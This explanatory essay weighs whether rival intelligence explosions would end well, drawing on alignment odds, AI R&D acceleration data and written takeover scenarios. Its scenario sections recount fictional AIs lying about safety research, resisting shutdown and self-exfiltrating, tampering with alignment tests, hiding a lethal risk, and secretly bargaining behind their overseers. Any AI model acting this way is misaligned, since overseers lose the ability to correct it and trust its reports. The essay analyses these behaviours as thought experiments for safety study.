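# Would several competing intelligence explosions with different safety practices turn out mostly well?

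## What is the question, and what would count as a mostly good outcome?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems fast enough that progress becomes self-reinforcing. The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, quotes the passage and links it to recursive self-improvement, the current name for this mechanism. Good's machine would now be called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

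Good wrote about a single machine, but later versions of the argument consider total research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) contrasts the growth of the world's research effort, which is below 5 per cent a year, with the much faster growth of the cognitive work that AI systems can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation used to train notable models has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, and improvements after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another threefold. Together, these gains improve the best models as if training computation grew more than thirtyfold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI does about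 as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect progress to be fastest in fields like mathematics and computer science, and slowest where experiments are long or expensive.

At that speed, small differences in timing become large differences in progress. If progress runs ten times as fast as before, a project that is three months ahead has made two and a half more years of progress at the old rate. A "project" here is a company, state or other group that develops its own frontier AI, and its lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next project does.

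### Several projects, several explosions

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI were all building frontier models, and two or more of them could go through an intelligence explosion weeks, months or years apart. Each would have taken its own precautions, so each might end up with a different kind of system. An aligned system pursues the goals its developers or overseers intend, while a misaligned system pursues goals they did not intend and would reject. These definitions don't depend on whether the goals are good, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned.

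A project has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead of all its rivals to take control of the world. If the first project to achieve an intelligence explosion gains this advantage, the other projects' safety practices hardly matter. The outcome is then unipolar, with one dominant power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lasting version of this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can permanently fend off internal and external threats to its position. A singleton could be a machine or a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government with real powers or a set of self-enforcing global norms. An outcome is multipolar when several powers remain and none can remove the others.

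The three invented projects below illustrate what you would need to know to judge a multipolar case. The last column gives each project's resource share, which is the fraction of all usable resources, on Earth and in space, that its system or the system's principals (the people or institutions it acts for) end up controlling.

| Project | Explosion begins | Safety measures | Chance that its system is aligned | Final resource share |
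|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Long testing, outside reviewers | 80% | 60% |
| B | Month 3 | Some testing, cut short to catch up | 50% | 30% |
| C | Month 12 | Almost none | 10% | 10% |

All the numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The columns also depend on one another. A's long testing delays it, and that delay is part of what people in the field call the alignment tax, the speed or capability that a project gives up to make its system safe. If A had tested for less time, it would have started sooner and perhaps finished with more than 60 per cent, but its chance of alignment would have been lower than 80 per cent. The last column is the hardest to fill in, because it depends on what the systems do to one another, and a misaligned system may seize things that an aligned one would leave alone.

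With the table's numbers, aligned systems end up with an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 per cent of resources. The chance that they hold more than half is 80 per cent, which is the chance that A's system is aligned, because B and C have only 40 per cent between them. So "would it turn out mostly well?" could mean "is a good outcome likely?" or "how good is the outcome on average?", and the answers can differ.

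### Three standards for "mostly good"

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or alignment succeeds and AI then solves the remaining problems. If that view were right, a single standard would be enough to judge outcomes. But it is hard to maintain when there are several projects, since one project's system may be aligned and another's not. People who disagree about whether such a world is "good" may be applying different standards, and at least three are worth distinguishing.

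The least demanding standard for a mostly good outcome is that humanity survives and lives well, meaning that people are alive, healthy, reasonably free and much richer than today, whatever happens elsewhere. A stricter standard is that aligned systems hold most resources, which in the table means more than half of the last column. The strictest is that the world realises most of the value the future could have had. A very pleasant world can fall far short of this last standard, because it compares the outcome with the best one achievable.

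Suppose A's system is aligned and B's and C's are not, and that the shares come out very differently from the table. The three reach a settlement early on. A's system keeps the Solar System, because a war over it would cost the others more than it is worth to them, and B's and C's systems take everything else they can reach. On Earth nobody is poor and few people are ill. By the first standard this is a splendid result. But the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so the aligned system holds a vanishingly small part of the total and the second standard fails. The third fails too if the distant resources could have supported something of great value and instead go to purposes that no human would endorse. (Someone who thinks that a good life for everyone on Earth is already nearly all that matters would disagree about the third.)

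Other outcomes could also meet one standard and fail another. Aligned systems might hold nine tenths of all resources after C's system has engineered a plague that killed most people. Or every system might be aligned and answer to a handful of people who want little beyond their own power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this danger, human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, separately from AI takeover, and better alignment would not prevent it. Such an outcome meets the second standard but would probably fail the other two.

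### The hopeful argument and the fearful one

The hopeful argument is that more projects make at least one aligned superintelligence more likely. If A were the only project and its system came out misaligned, no aligned superintelligence would exist. If B and C also try, and each project succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of at least one aligned superintelligence. Its principals could use it to restrain the misaligned systems by strengthening defences, exposing what those systems are doing, and bargaining from a position of some power.

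The same probabilities also support the fearful argument. The chance that all three projects succeed is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, so there is a 96 per cent chance of at least one misaligned superintelligence, and one may be enough to ruin the world for everyone. If each misaligned system has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, whatever its share of resources, the risk is 2 per cent with A alone and about 15 per cent with all three. More than half of that 15 per cent comes from C, which has the smallest share.

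As projects are added, the probability of at least one aligned system and the probability of at least one misaligned system both approach 1, so the two arguments do not contradict each other. People who favour different arguments mostly disagree about how much a single aligned system can protect and how much a single misaligned one can destroy.

If A's lead were decisive and A took everything, aligned systems would hold all resources with 80 per cent probability and none with 20 per cent. When B and C also compete, as in the table, the average aligned share falls from 80 to 64 per cent, but the chance of having no aligned system also falls, from 20 to 9 per cent. Whether that is better depends on how much a partial share is worth compared with the whole, and on which developer would otherwise have taken everything. If careless C had started early enough to do so, the chance of an aligned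 outcome would have been 10 per cent, and almost any competition would have been an improvement.

The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the projects fail independently. Developers use similar training methods, and a flaw in a shared method could misalign every system trained with it. In the extreme case, where B and C never succeed unless A does, the chance of at least one aligned system drops from 91 to 80 per cent, the same as with A alone. The chance of at least one misaligned system changes little and cannot fall below 90 per cent, because C alone fails that often. With these numbers, correlated failures weaken the hopeful argument more than the fearful one. If all three projects were as careful as A, correlated failures would weaken the fearful argument as well.

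### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

AI systems already do a large part of the routine work of AI research. Anthropic claimed in May 2026, as Salvaggio notes, that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though. Better evidence came in the autumn from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026.

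METR relied heavily on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on many tests. Since October 2025 those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the summary that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the present speed-up, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

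The central figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier than most real research. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it might help other developers go faster. Anthropic had invited the study and was about to sell shares to the public, so it had some reason to want to look fast. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

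Even taken at face value, a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, because AI could not keep improving itself without human researchers. METR learnt from Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still secondary. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

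The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the models improve only twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate how much AI helps them (the figure comes from interviews and informal polls), or most of the work that AI speeds up is not what limits progress.

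In an intelligence explosion, the speedup in AI progress would keep growing as each generation of models sped up work on the next, whereas a constant doubling of the pace would only make the trend steeper. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view changed several times as more information came in. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

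OpenAI has reported movement in the same direction. On November 17, 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety assessment. "High" is one level below "Critical", the model's rating for cybersecurity (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

Forecasts vary widely. Salvaggio, writing after METR's report, still treats the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement as speculative. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

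## What happens in the scenarios that have been written out?

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and the most detailed accounts of how aligned and misaligned superintelligences might divide the world are stories. Forecasters write them month by month, with invented companies, to test whether a sequence of events is coherent. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which has two endings. The writers, a group called the AI Futures Project, repeatedly asked what would happen next and started over from scratch many times. They first finished the "race" ending, in which everyone dies. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

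The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal in the introduction. But a long story is unlikely to come true in full even if each step is likely. For example, if each of ten steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, all ten would happen only about 11 per cent of the time. Some steps in these stories are much less likely than that. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, recalls in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team gave the particular goals of its misaligned AI perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The scenarios are therefore more useful as thought experiments than as forecasts. Readers can't use them to estimate how probable a deal between superintelligences is, but can see what would have to be true for one to happen and which assumptions to change to get a different ending.

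### A deal from a position of strength

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The Chinese company DeepCent has access to a model that China stole from OpenBrain and is only a few months behind in autumn 2027. OpenBrain's researchers then find that their best system, Agent-4, has been lying to them about safety research. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English that people can read.

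The alignment tax is large, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, whereas Agent-4 could speed it up 70-fold. By December OpenBrain has lost its entire lead, but extra computing power saves its position. The US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. The merger also removes most of the competition, so only two projects matter by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

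This advantage lets OpenBrain be careful and still pull ahead. Safer-2 is aligned. In February 2028 Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model, and in April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that seems right to everyone present, and the method fails. Safer-4 happens to be aligned in this ending, but OpenBrain's staff aren't certain of it. Earlier AIs wrote most of its safety case (the argument that it is safe to use), and the staff know they couldn't notice a mistake until it was too late.

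In July 2028 DeepCent's superintelligence, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal without telling its Chinese overseers. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources for its own research projects. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They divide the resources through something closer to a calculation in game theory than a negotiation, and the exact split isn't given. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, and will even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra per cent of resources.

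Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. The public sees an ordinary peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House the real terms, while DeepCent-2 tells its overseers only the public version.

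In one of AI 2027's two endings, by 2030 a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, the United States controls a world government in all but name, poverty has disappeared and people are settling the Solar System. Whether this ending is good depends partly on one's view of the committee of ten to twenty executives and officials whom the superintelligence obeys. The AI Futures Project's own summary calls this part of the story a committee takeover, though one whose members happen to use their power mostly for good. A forum post, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the two endings more harshly, as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

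The race ending, in which the committee votes to keep going, also has a Consensus-1. The American and Chinese systems are both misaligned in this ending, and they settle their differences by designing the new AI together. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no sign that either side breaks the bargain. Humanity still dies, because neither system was acting on its behalf. An enforcer of this kind protects the parties that design it, so people are safe only if at least one of those parties is aligned.

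### Three American companies a month apart

The slowdown ending starts with one dominant company. In reality, several companies were close together in the lead at the start of 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what would follow if that continued. Steven Veld wrote it during a training programme for alignment researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in the choices.

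Veld makes two main changes to the original story. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. He also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, which both push towards a good ending, and he makes AI persuasion more important, which mostly helps the misaligned systems.

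| Company | Position in early 2027 | Computing power spent on safety, summer 2027 | What becomes of its system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | One month ahead | 3% | Agent-4, misaligned and working against its developers |
| NeuroMorph | One month behind | 9%, up from 4% | Alignment uncertain; the company merges with Elaris |
| Elaris Labs | One month behind | 7% | Elara-3, mostly aligned |
| DeepCent (China) | More than six months behind | Not specified | Deep-1, later Deep-2, misaligned |

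The percentages don't explain the results, since NeuroMorph spends the most on safety but Elaris gets the aligned system. Elaris had kept its earlier models' reasoning readable for longer than its rivals did. It then used NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of models to switch to a faster, unreadable kind of reasoning without bringing back the bad behaviour it had seen before. DeepCent builds Deep-1 from a stolen OpenBrain model, so the two misaligned systems have a common ancestor. Such borrowing and theft are one way the projects' chances of alignment become correlated.

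The first public shock comes in spring. NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 updates the software behind a hospital network's medication dispensers and removes a safety check to make it faster. It identifies the risk of overdoses but doesn't tell the engineers. Four intensive-care patients die. Protests follow, and Congress makes the companies hand over their best models for government testing and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. Veld considers this one of the benefits of competition, because companies racing for customers release powerful systems early, and the public learns what those systems can do while there is still time to react. A commenter on the scenario finds the reaction implausible and guesses that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people to cause it.

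In September Agent-4 concludes that OpenBrain may soon shut it down. It helps Chinese hackers copy it, and in DeepCent's data centres the copy finds Deep-1, which is also misaligned and chooses to cooperate rather than expose it. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but the alliance holds because neither can.

A leaked memo about Agent-4 then alarms the American public. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the White House orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3's account is accurate, but Agent-4 is more intelligent and has tampered with the evidence, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. They are still bad enough for the president to shut Agent-4 down and let Elara-3 continue under strict controls. By November, DeepCent has overtaken the United States with Agent-4's secret help. The president forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing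 power to Elaris, which now devotes 20 per cent of its own to alignment and control. As in the slowdown ending, the competition has narrowed to one American project and one Chinese one.

But Agent-4 has copied itself out of DeepCent's data centres and is still running elsewhere. It now publishes itself and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. Through them it gains influence over weapons, as Deep-2 does in China, and it works with terrorist groups on biological agents. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They also know they are running out of time, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon outgrow them.

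Agent-4 and Deep-2 decide to force a confrontation. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates in a limited way, on Elara-3's advice. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke the world war they would need, so they offer Elara-3 a settlement. Elara-3 would decide what happens to Earth. Of everything else, Deep-2 would get 50 per cent, Agent-4 would get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 would hold the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

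### Why the weaker side gets three quarters

In the slowdown ending the stronger side gets most of space. Here the stronger side gets a quarter, although Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war. Veld gives two reasons for this. War is bad in itself for Elara-3, because it cares about the people who would die in it, and its opponents don't. Elara-3 is also cautious in the way most people are and would accept a small certain share to avoid a risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are much readier to gamble. If they do nothing, the United States will leave them behind and they will end up with nothing anyway, and if they win, they gain whole galaxies. (Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any country that hosts Agent-4.)

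The aligned side gives up a lot by accepting 25 per cent of space. If the 10 per cent estimate is right and the winner of a war takes all of space, fighting would give it about 90 per cent on average. The deal is therefore terrible for someone who wants aligned systems to hold as much of the universe as possible. It looks sensible to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today, because it secures the whole of Earth, while war carries a one-in-ten chance of losing them all and would kill many even in victory. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the principals value. If they mostly want humanity to survive and live well, they have a reason to give up space for little in return, and an opponent who knows this can ask for more.

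The 10 per cent is the misaligned systems' own estimate, made before the December crisis, and it leaves out a nuclear war that nobody wins. Still, assuming the same all-or-nothing war, the chance of losing would have to reach 75 per cent before the deal looked good in terms of space alone.

Kokotajlo raises a related doubt in his comments on the scenario. He writes that the United States might simply have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. The series of upheavals followed by a grand treaty feels to him a bit too fast and optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs. That is weak support, since the players are people guessing how superintelligences would behave. He does accept that Agent-4 giving up without a fight was a flaw in the slowdown ending of his own earlier work.

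### What Consensus-1 does, and how it could fail

The three systems need more than a promise to secure the settlement, because circumstances will change. Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to get rid of the other two or, less probably, they could find a decisive weapon first. All three want the bargain to survive such a change, so they design a Consensus-1 together, as in the slowdown ending. Veld compares this to people accepting a government above them so that their neighbours can't rob them. Consensus-1 publicly enforces an arms-control treaty on AI and secretly guarantees the division of space, which only the three systems and a few senior Americans know about.

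Building it takes most of 2028, because Consensus-1 has to run on the majority of the world's AI chips and factories need nearly a year to make enough of the special ones. The parties need cruder guarantees in the meantime:

- Governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model.
- Intelligence agencies hunt for hidden computing power, hoping to keep it below 5 per cent of the total.
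- The United States runs a huge surveillance effort to check that Agent-4 isn't adding to its biological weapons.
- Later, tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm what each data centre is doing, and more of the machines come back on.

The economy nearly collapses, and some governments talk of leaving the treaty. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 is in place and a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow authoritarian governments, and countries join a US-led world government. Humanity spreads through its quarter of space but never gets the other three quarters.

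Things could go wrong at several points. The three systems have to align Consensus-1 to their agreement, and they aren't entirely sure they have succeeded, since alignment is hard even for superintelligences. The verification devices work only because people had invested in them years earlier. And until the new chips are ready, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are prepared to return to their plan for taking over.

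Veld says in a note that the deal could have collapsed, and that the two systems would then have attempted a takeover, followed by a world war. He finds both outcomes plausible and hard to rank by likelihood. He chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model, so its good ending is not evidence that such deals tend to hold.

Two scenarios end with the same kind of enforcer, but this isn't independent confirmation either, because Veld took the idea from the slowdown ending. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. The similarity surprised him, and he doesn't know whether it reflects something real or his own lack of imagination.

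The outcome depends on Elara-3, and he also admits that Elaris succeeds at aligning it partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. He gave little weight to the pressure that racing puts on safety, reasoning that OpenBrain spent only 3 per cent on alignment in the original story anyway. A more pessimistic writer could keep the three companies and the one-month gaps but have all the systems turn out misaligned. The story would then end much like the race ending, with a settlement that excludes people.

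### Rogue Replication

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), the trouble starts earlier and comes from many small actors. The story diverges from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, after a company releases a model that anyone can download and that can copy itself from one rented computer to the next. Ånestrand calls AIs rogue if they run and replicate without human oversight, even if they are still following someone's instructions.

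In this scenario, about 100,000 of these AI systems are running by November 2026. Seventy per cent only earn money, legally or illegally. Another 20 per cent work on cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have various goals, some of them benevolent, and 3 per cent try to cause harm. Governments target the harmful ones first but can't eliminate them, partly because systems from the other groups keep becoming destructive. Switching off most data centres would work but cost too much.

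These early rogues can't do much AI research themselves, but they matter because they make the technology harder for anyone to control. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2, and the American government responds by letting copies of Agent-2 conduct cyberattacks autonomously. Within a month the model is on sale on the black market. Rival companies also get it, and OpenBrain's lead shrinks to two months. A terrorist group uses it to work on a biological weapon. In August an engineered pandemic breaks out, and nobody knows whether it came from the terrorists or from careless laboratory research.

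In October, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer system, escapes, and starts work on a successor, Agent-5. To prepare this part of the story, Ånestrand compared several earlier AI escape scenarios in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* He stressed that he was describing their assumptions, not judging which was most plausible.

After more than a year of crises caused by AI, the United States and China cooperate in earnest. They jointly build an aligned superintelligence, again called Consensus-1, and introduce secure hardware to cut the rogue systems off from computing power. Agent-5 has fewer resources than the two countries, but a war could destroy both sides, so it settles for territory in space. The world divides into two "half-worlds" of equal political weight, which expand into the Solar System together.

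China does much better here than in the other two settlements, where its government relies on a misaligned system that betrays it. In this one, it helps build the aligned system and keeps half of the world. Having more rogue actors also helps in Ånestrand's story, contrary to what one might expect, because the damage they do creates the political will for cooperation. Without that damage, the two governments might not have worked together in time. But the story needs a catastrophe bad enough to frighten governments and mild enough that they can still function, and nothing guarantees one of that size.

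### What the endings depend on

The slowdown ending depends most on the American advantage in computing power, which lets OpenBrain give up its lead and then regain it. *AI 202X*, another variation on the story, considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and estimates that the supply of new chips to the United States would fall to about an eighteenth of its previous level. If China's supply held up better, the slowdown ending might become very unlikely. One possible result is the reverse, in which a weak aligned system faces a powerful misaligned one.

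Every settlement also requires a misaligned system that will leave Earth alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that theirs cares little about the planet, but in the race ending Agent-4's successors cover its surface with data centres and laboratories. Agent-4 therefore has a use for Earth, and gives it up only when someone strong enough offers it something better. An AI whose goals concerned people, or Earth in particular, might refuse such a deal. The deals work because the writers made their misaligned AI want knowledge and resources, which it can get from distant stars. Lifland gives that guess about its goals a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, although some other goals would permit a similar trade.

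All the settlements also end with one superintelligence enforcing the rules for everyone, which is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. The period with several independent powers lasts months, or a year or two at most. None of the stories has rival superintelligences coexisting for decades under no higher authority, so they don't help in judging whether such a balance could last.

The outcome also depends on how fast events move. The AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the leading country would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. This follows only if a lead of a few months makes a large difference. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which AI runs out of good training data and stops improving, and smaller, cheaper models spread widely. It has one benign ending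 and one in which open systems contribute to cyberattacks and destroy trust, but no one becomes able to divide up the galaxy.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, doesn't recommend any of the endings it has written about competing explosions. It presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and that plan keeps several competitors but rules out intelligence explosions. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and safely.

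The table sets the endings against the three standards for a mostly good outcome.

| Ending | Leads | Who is aligned | Final shares | What held the deal together | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | OpenBrain loses a lead of a few months, then regains a small one with five times the computing power | Safer-4 (US) aligned; DeepCent-2 (China) misaligned | Most of space to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | Consensus-1, on chips that run nothing else | People live well: yes, under a small committee. Aligned majority: yes. Most possible value: depends on the committee |
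| *AI 2027*, race | China a few months behind OpenBrain | Neither side's system | Everything to misaligned systems | Consensus-1, between misaligned systems | None |
| Competition scenario, 2026 | Three US companies within a month; China six months behind, then briefly ahead | Elara-3 (US) mostly aligned; Agent-4 and Deep-2 misaligned | Deep-2 50%, Agent-4 25%, Elara-3 25% and Earth | Shutdowns and inspections, then Consensus-1 | People live well: yes, after a very hard year. Aligned majority: no. Most possible value: no, if value grows in step with resources |
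| Rogue Replication | About two months, after a leak | Consensus-1 (US and China jointly) aligned; Agent-5 misaligned | Territory in space for Agent-5; two half-worlds share the Solar System | Fear of mutual destruction, secure hardware and Consensus-1 | People live well: those who survive the pandemic. Aligned majority: depends on the size of Agent-5's territory. Most possible value: open |

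## Would the first superintelligence leave room for others?

In the written scenarios, every settlement requires a second superintelligence that can still resist when bargaining starts. If the first can disable its rivals before then, there will be no settlement of this kind. Whether it can depends on how quickly its head start gives it superior power and on what its rivals can do in the meantime.

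### From a lead in time to a lead in power

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them L weeks behind the other, and capability doubles every d weeks. At any moment the leader has gone through L/d more doublings than the follower, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times as great. ("Capability" has to mean something that can double, such as the amount of research a system does in a day.)

Seven weeks is a realistic lead. It is about the median time that a model has stayed at the top of a capabilities index published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

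| Capability doubles every | Doublings in seven weeks | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 2 weeks | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 1 week | 7 | 128 times |

With a ratio of 1.3, the leader is like a company with 30 per cent more staff than its rival, while with a ratio of 128 it can put 128 researchers on a problem for every one of the follower's.

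The ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's stays the same as long as the doubling time does. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time may shrink, and a fixed lead in time would then become a growing lead in capability. Suppose the first doubling takes 16 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In this model, capability reaches infinity after 32 weeks. When the leader has s weeks left until that point, a follower seven weeks behind has s + 7, and the ratio of their capabilities is 1 + 7/s. The ratio is 1.25 with 28 weeks left, 2 with seven weeks left, 8 with one week left and 50 with one day left, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero.

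No real process reaches infinity, and growth may not accelerate at all. The usual argument that it will accelerate concerns software alone. AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. This loop speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. It slows down if good ideas become so hard to find that each doubling of effort yields less than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to about a third each year, which means efficiency triples. If cumulative effort doubled over the same year, each doubling of effort gave about 1.6 doublings of efficiency, enough for a software-only explosion. If effort quadrupled, the figure is 0.8, which is not enough. Nobody measures research effort well enough to tell whether the loop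 would speed up.

With diminishing returns, a lead loses its value over time. For example, if the speed of improvement rises only with the square root of capability, then capability grows roughly with the square of time. A leader with a seven-week head start is then four times as capable as the follower seven weeks after the follower starts, but only 1.2 times as capable 70 weeks after.

Physical limits also restrict how far a leading project can pull ahead. A software explosion has to run on existing chips, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter takes nine months to double, which is far too slow to help within a seven-week lead. AI researchers also need those chips for experiments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. That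 is the labour of a million people, yet the overall speed-up they go on to consider is only tenfold. If each new model takes three months to train, a project seven weeks ahead can never be more than one generation ahead, except through improvements that need no retraining.

The leader also has to turn its superior research into a means of disarming opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure would bring only "subnuclear dominance", because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would require preventing that retaliation too, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage. A cyberweapon is software and might be ready within weeks, but sensors and interceptors have to be manufactured,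 which would probably take longer.

### How long the leads have been

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus, and each stayed on top for fewer than 100 days.

These leads are for individual models, and OpenAI often overtook its own. Epoch AI's scores and release dates also show how long a different company took to do better. Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI passed 23 days later. Anthropic took 56 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro and 84 to pass GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of the differences in score are within the margin of error, so the leads are less certain than these counts suggest.

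Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By Epoch AI's count, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks. But Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering, or about 11 weeks at the same pace. If software engineering matters more than mathematics for automating AI research, Anthropic was leading the race to automate it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a month later Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Fable 5.1.

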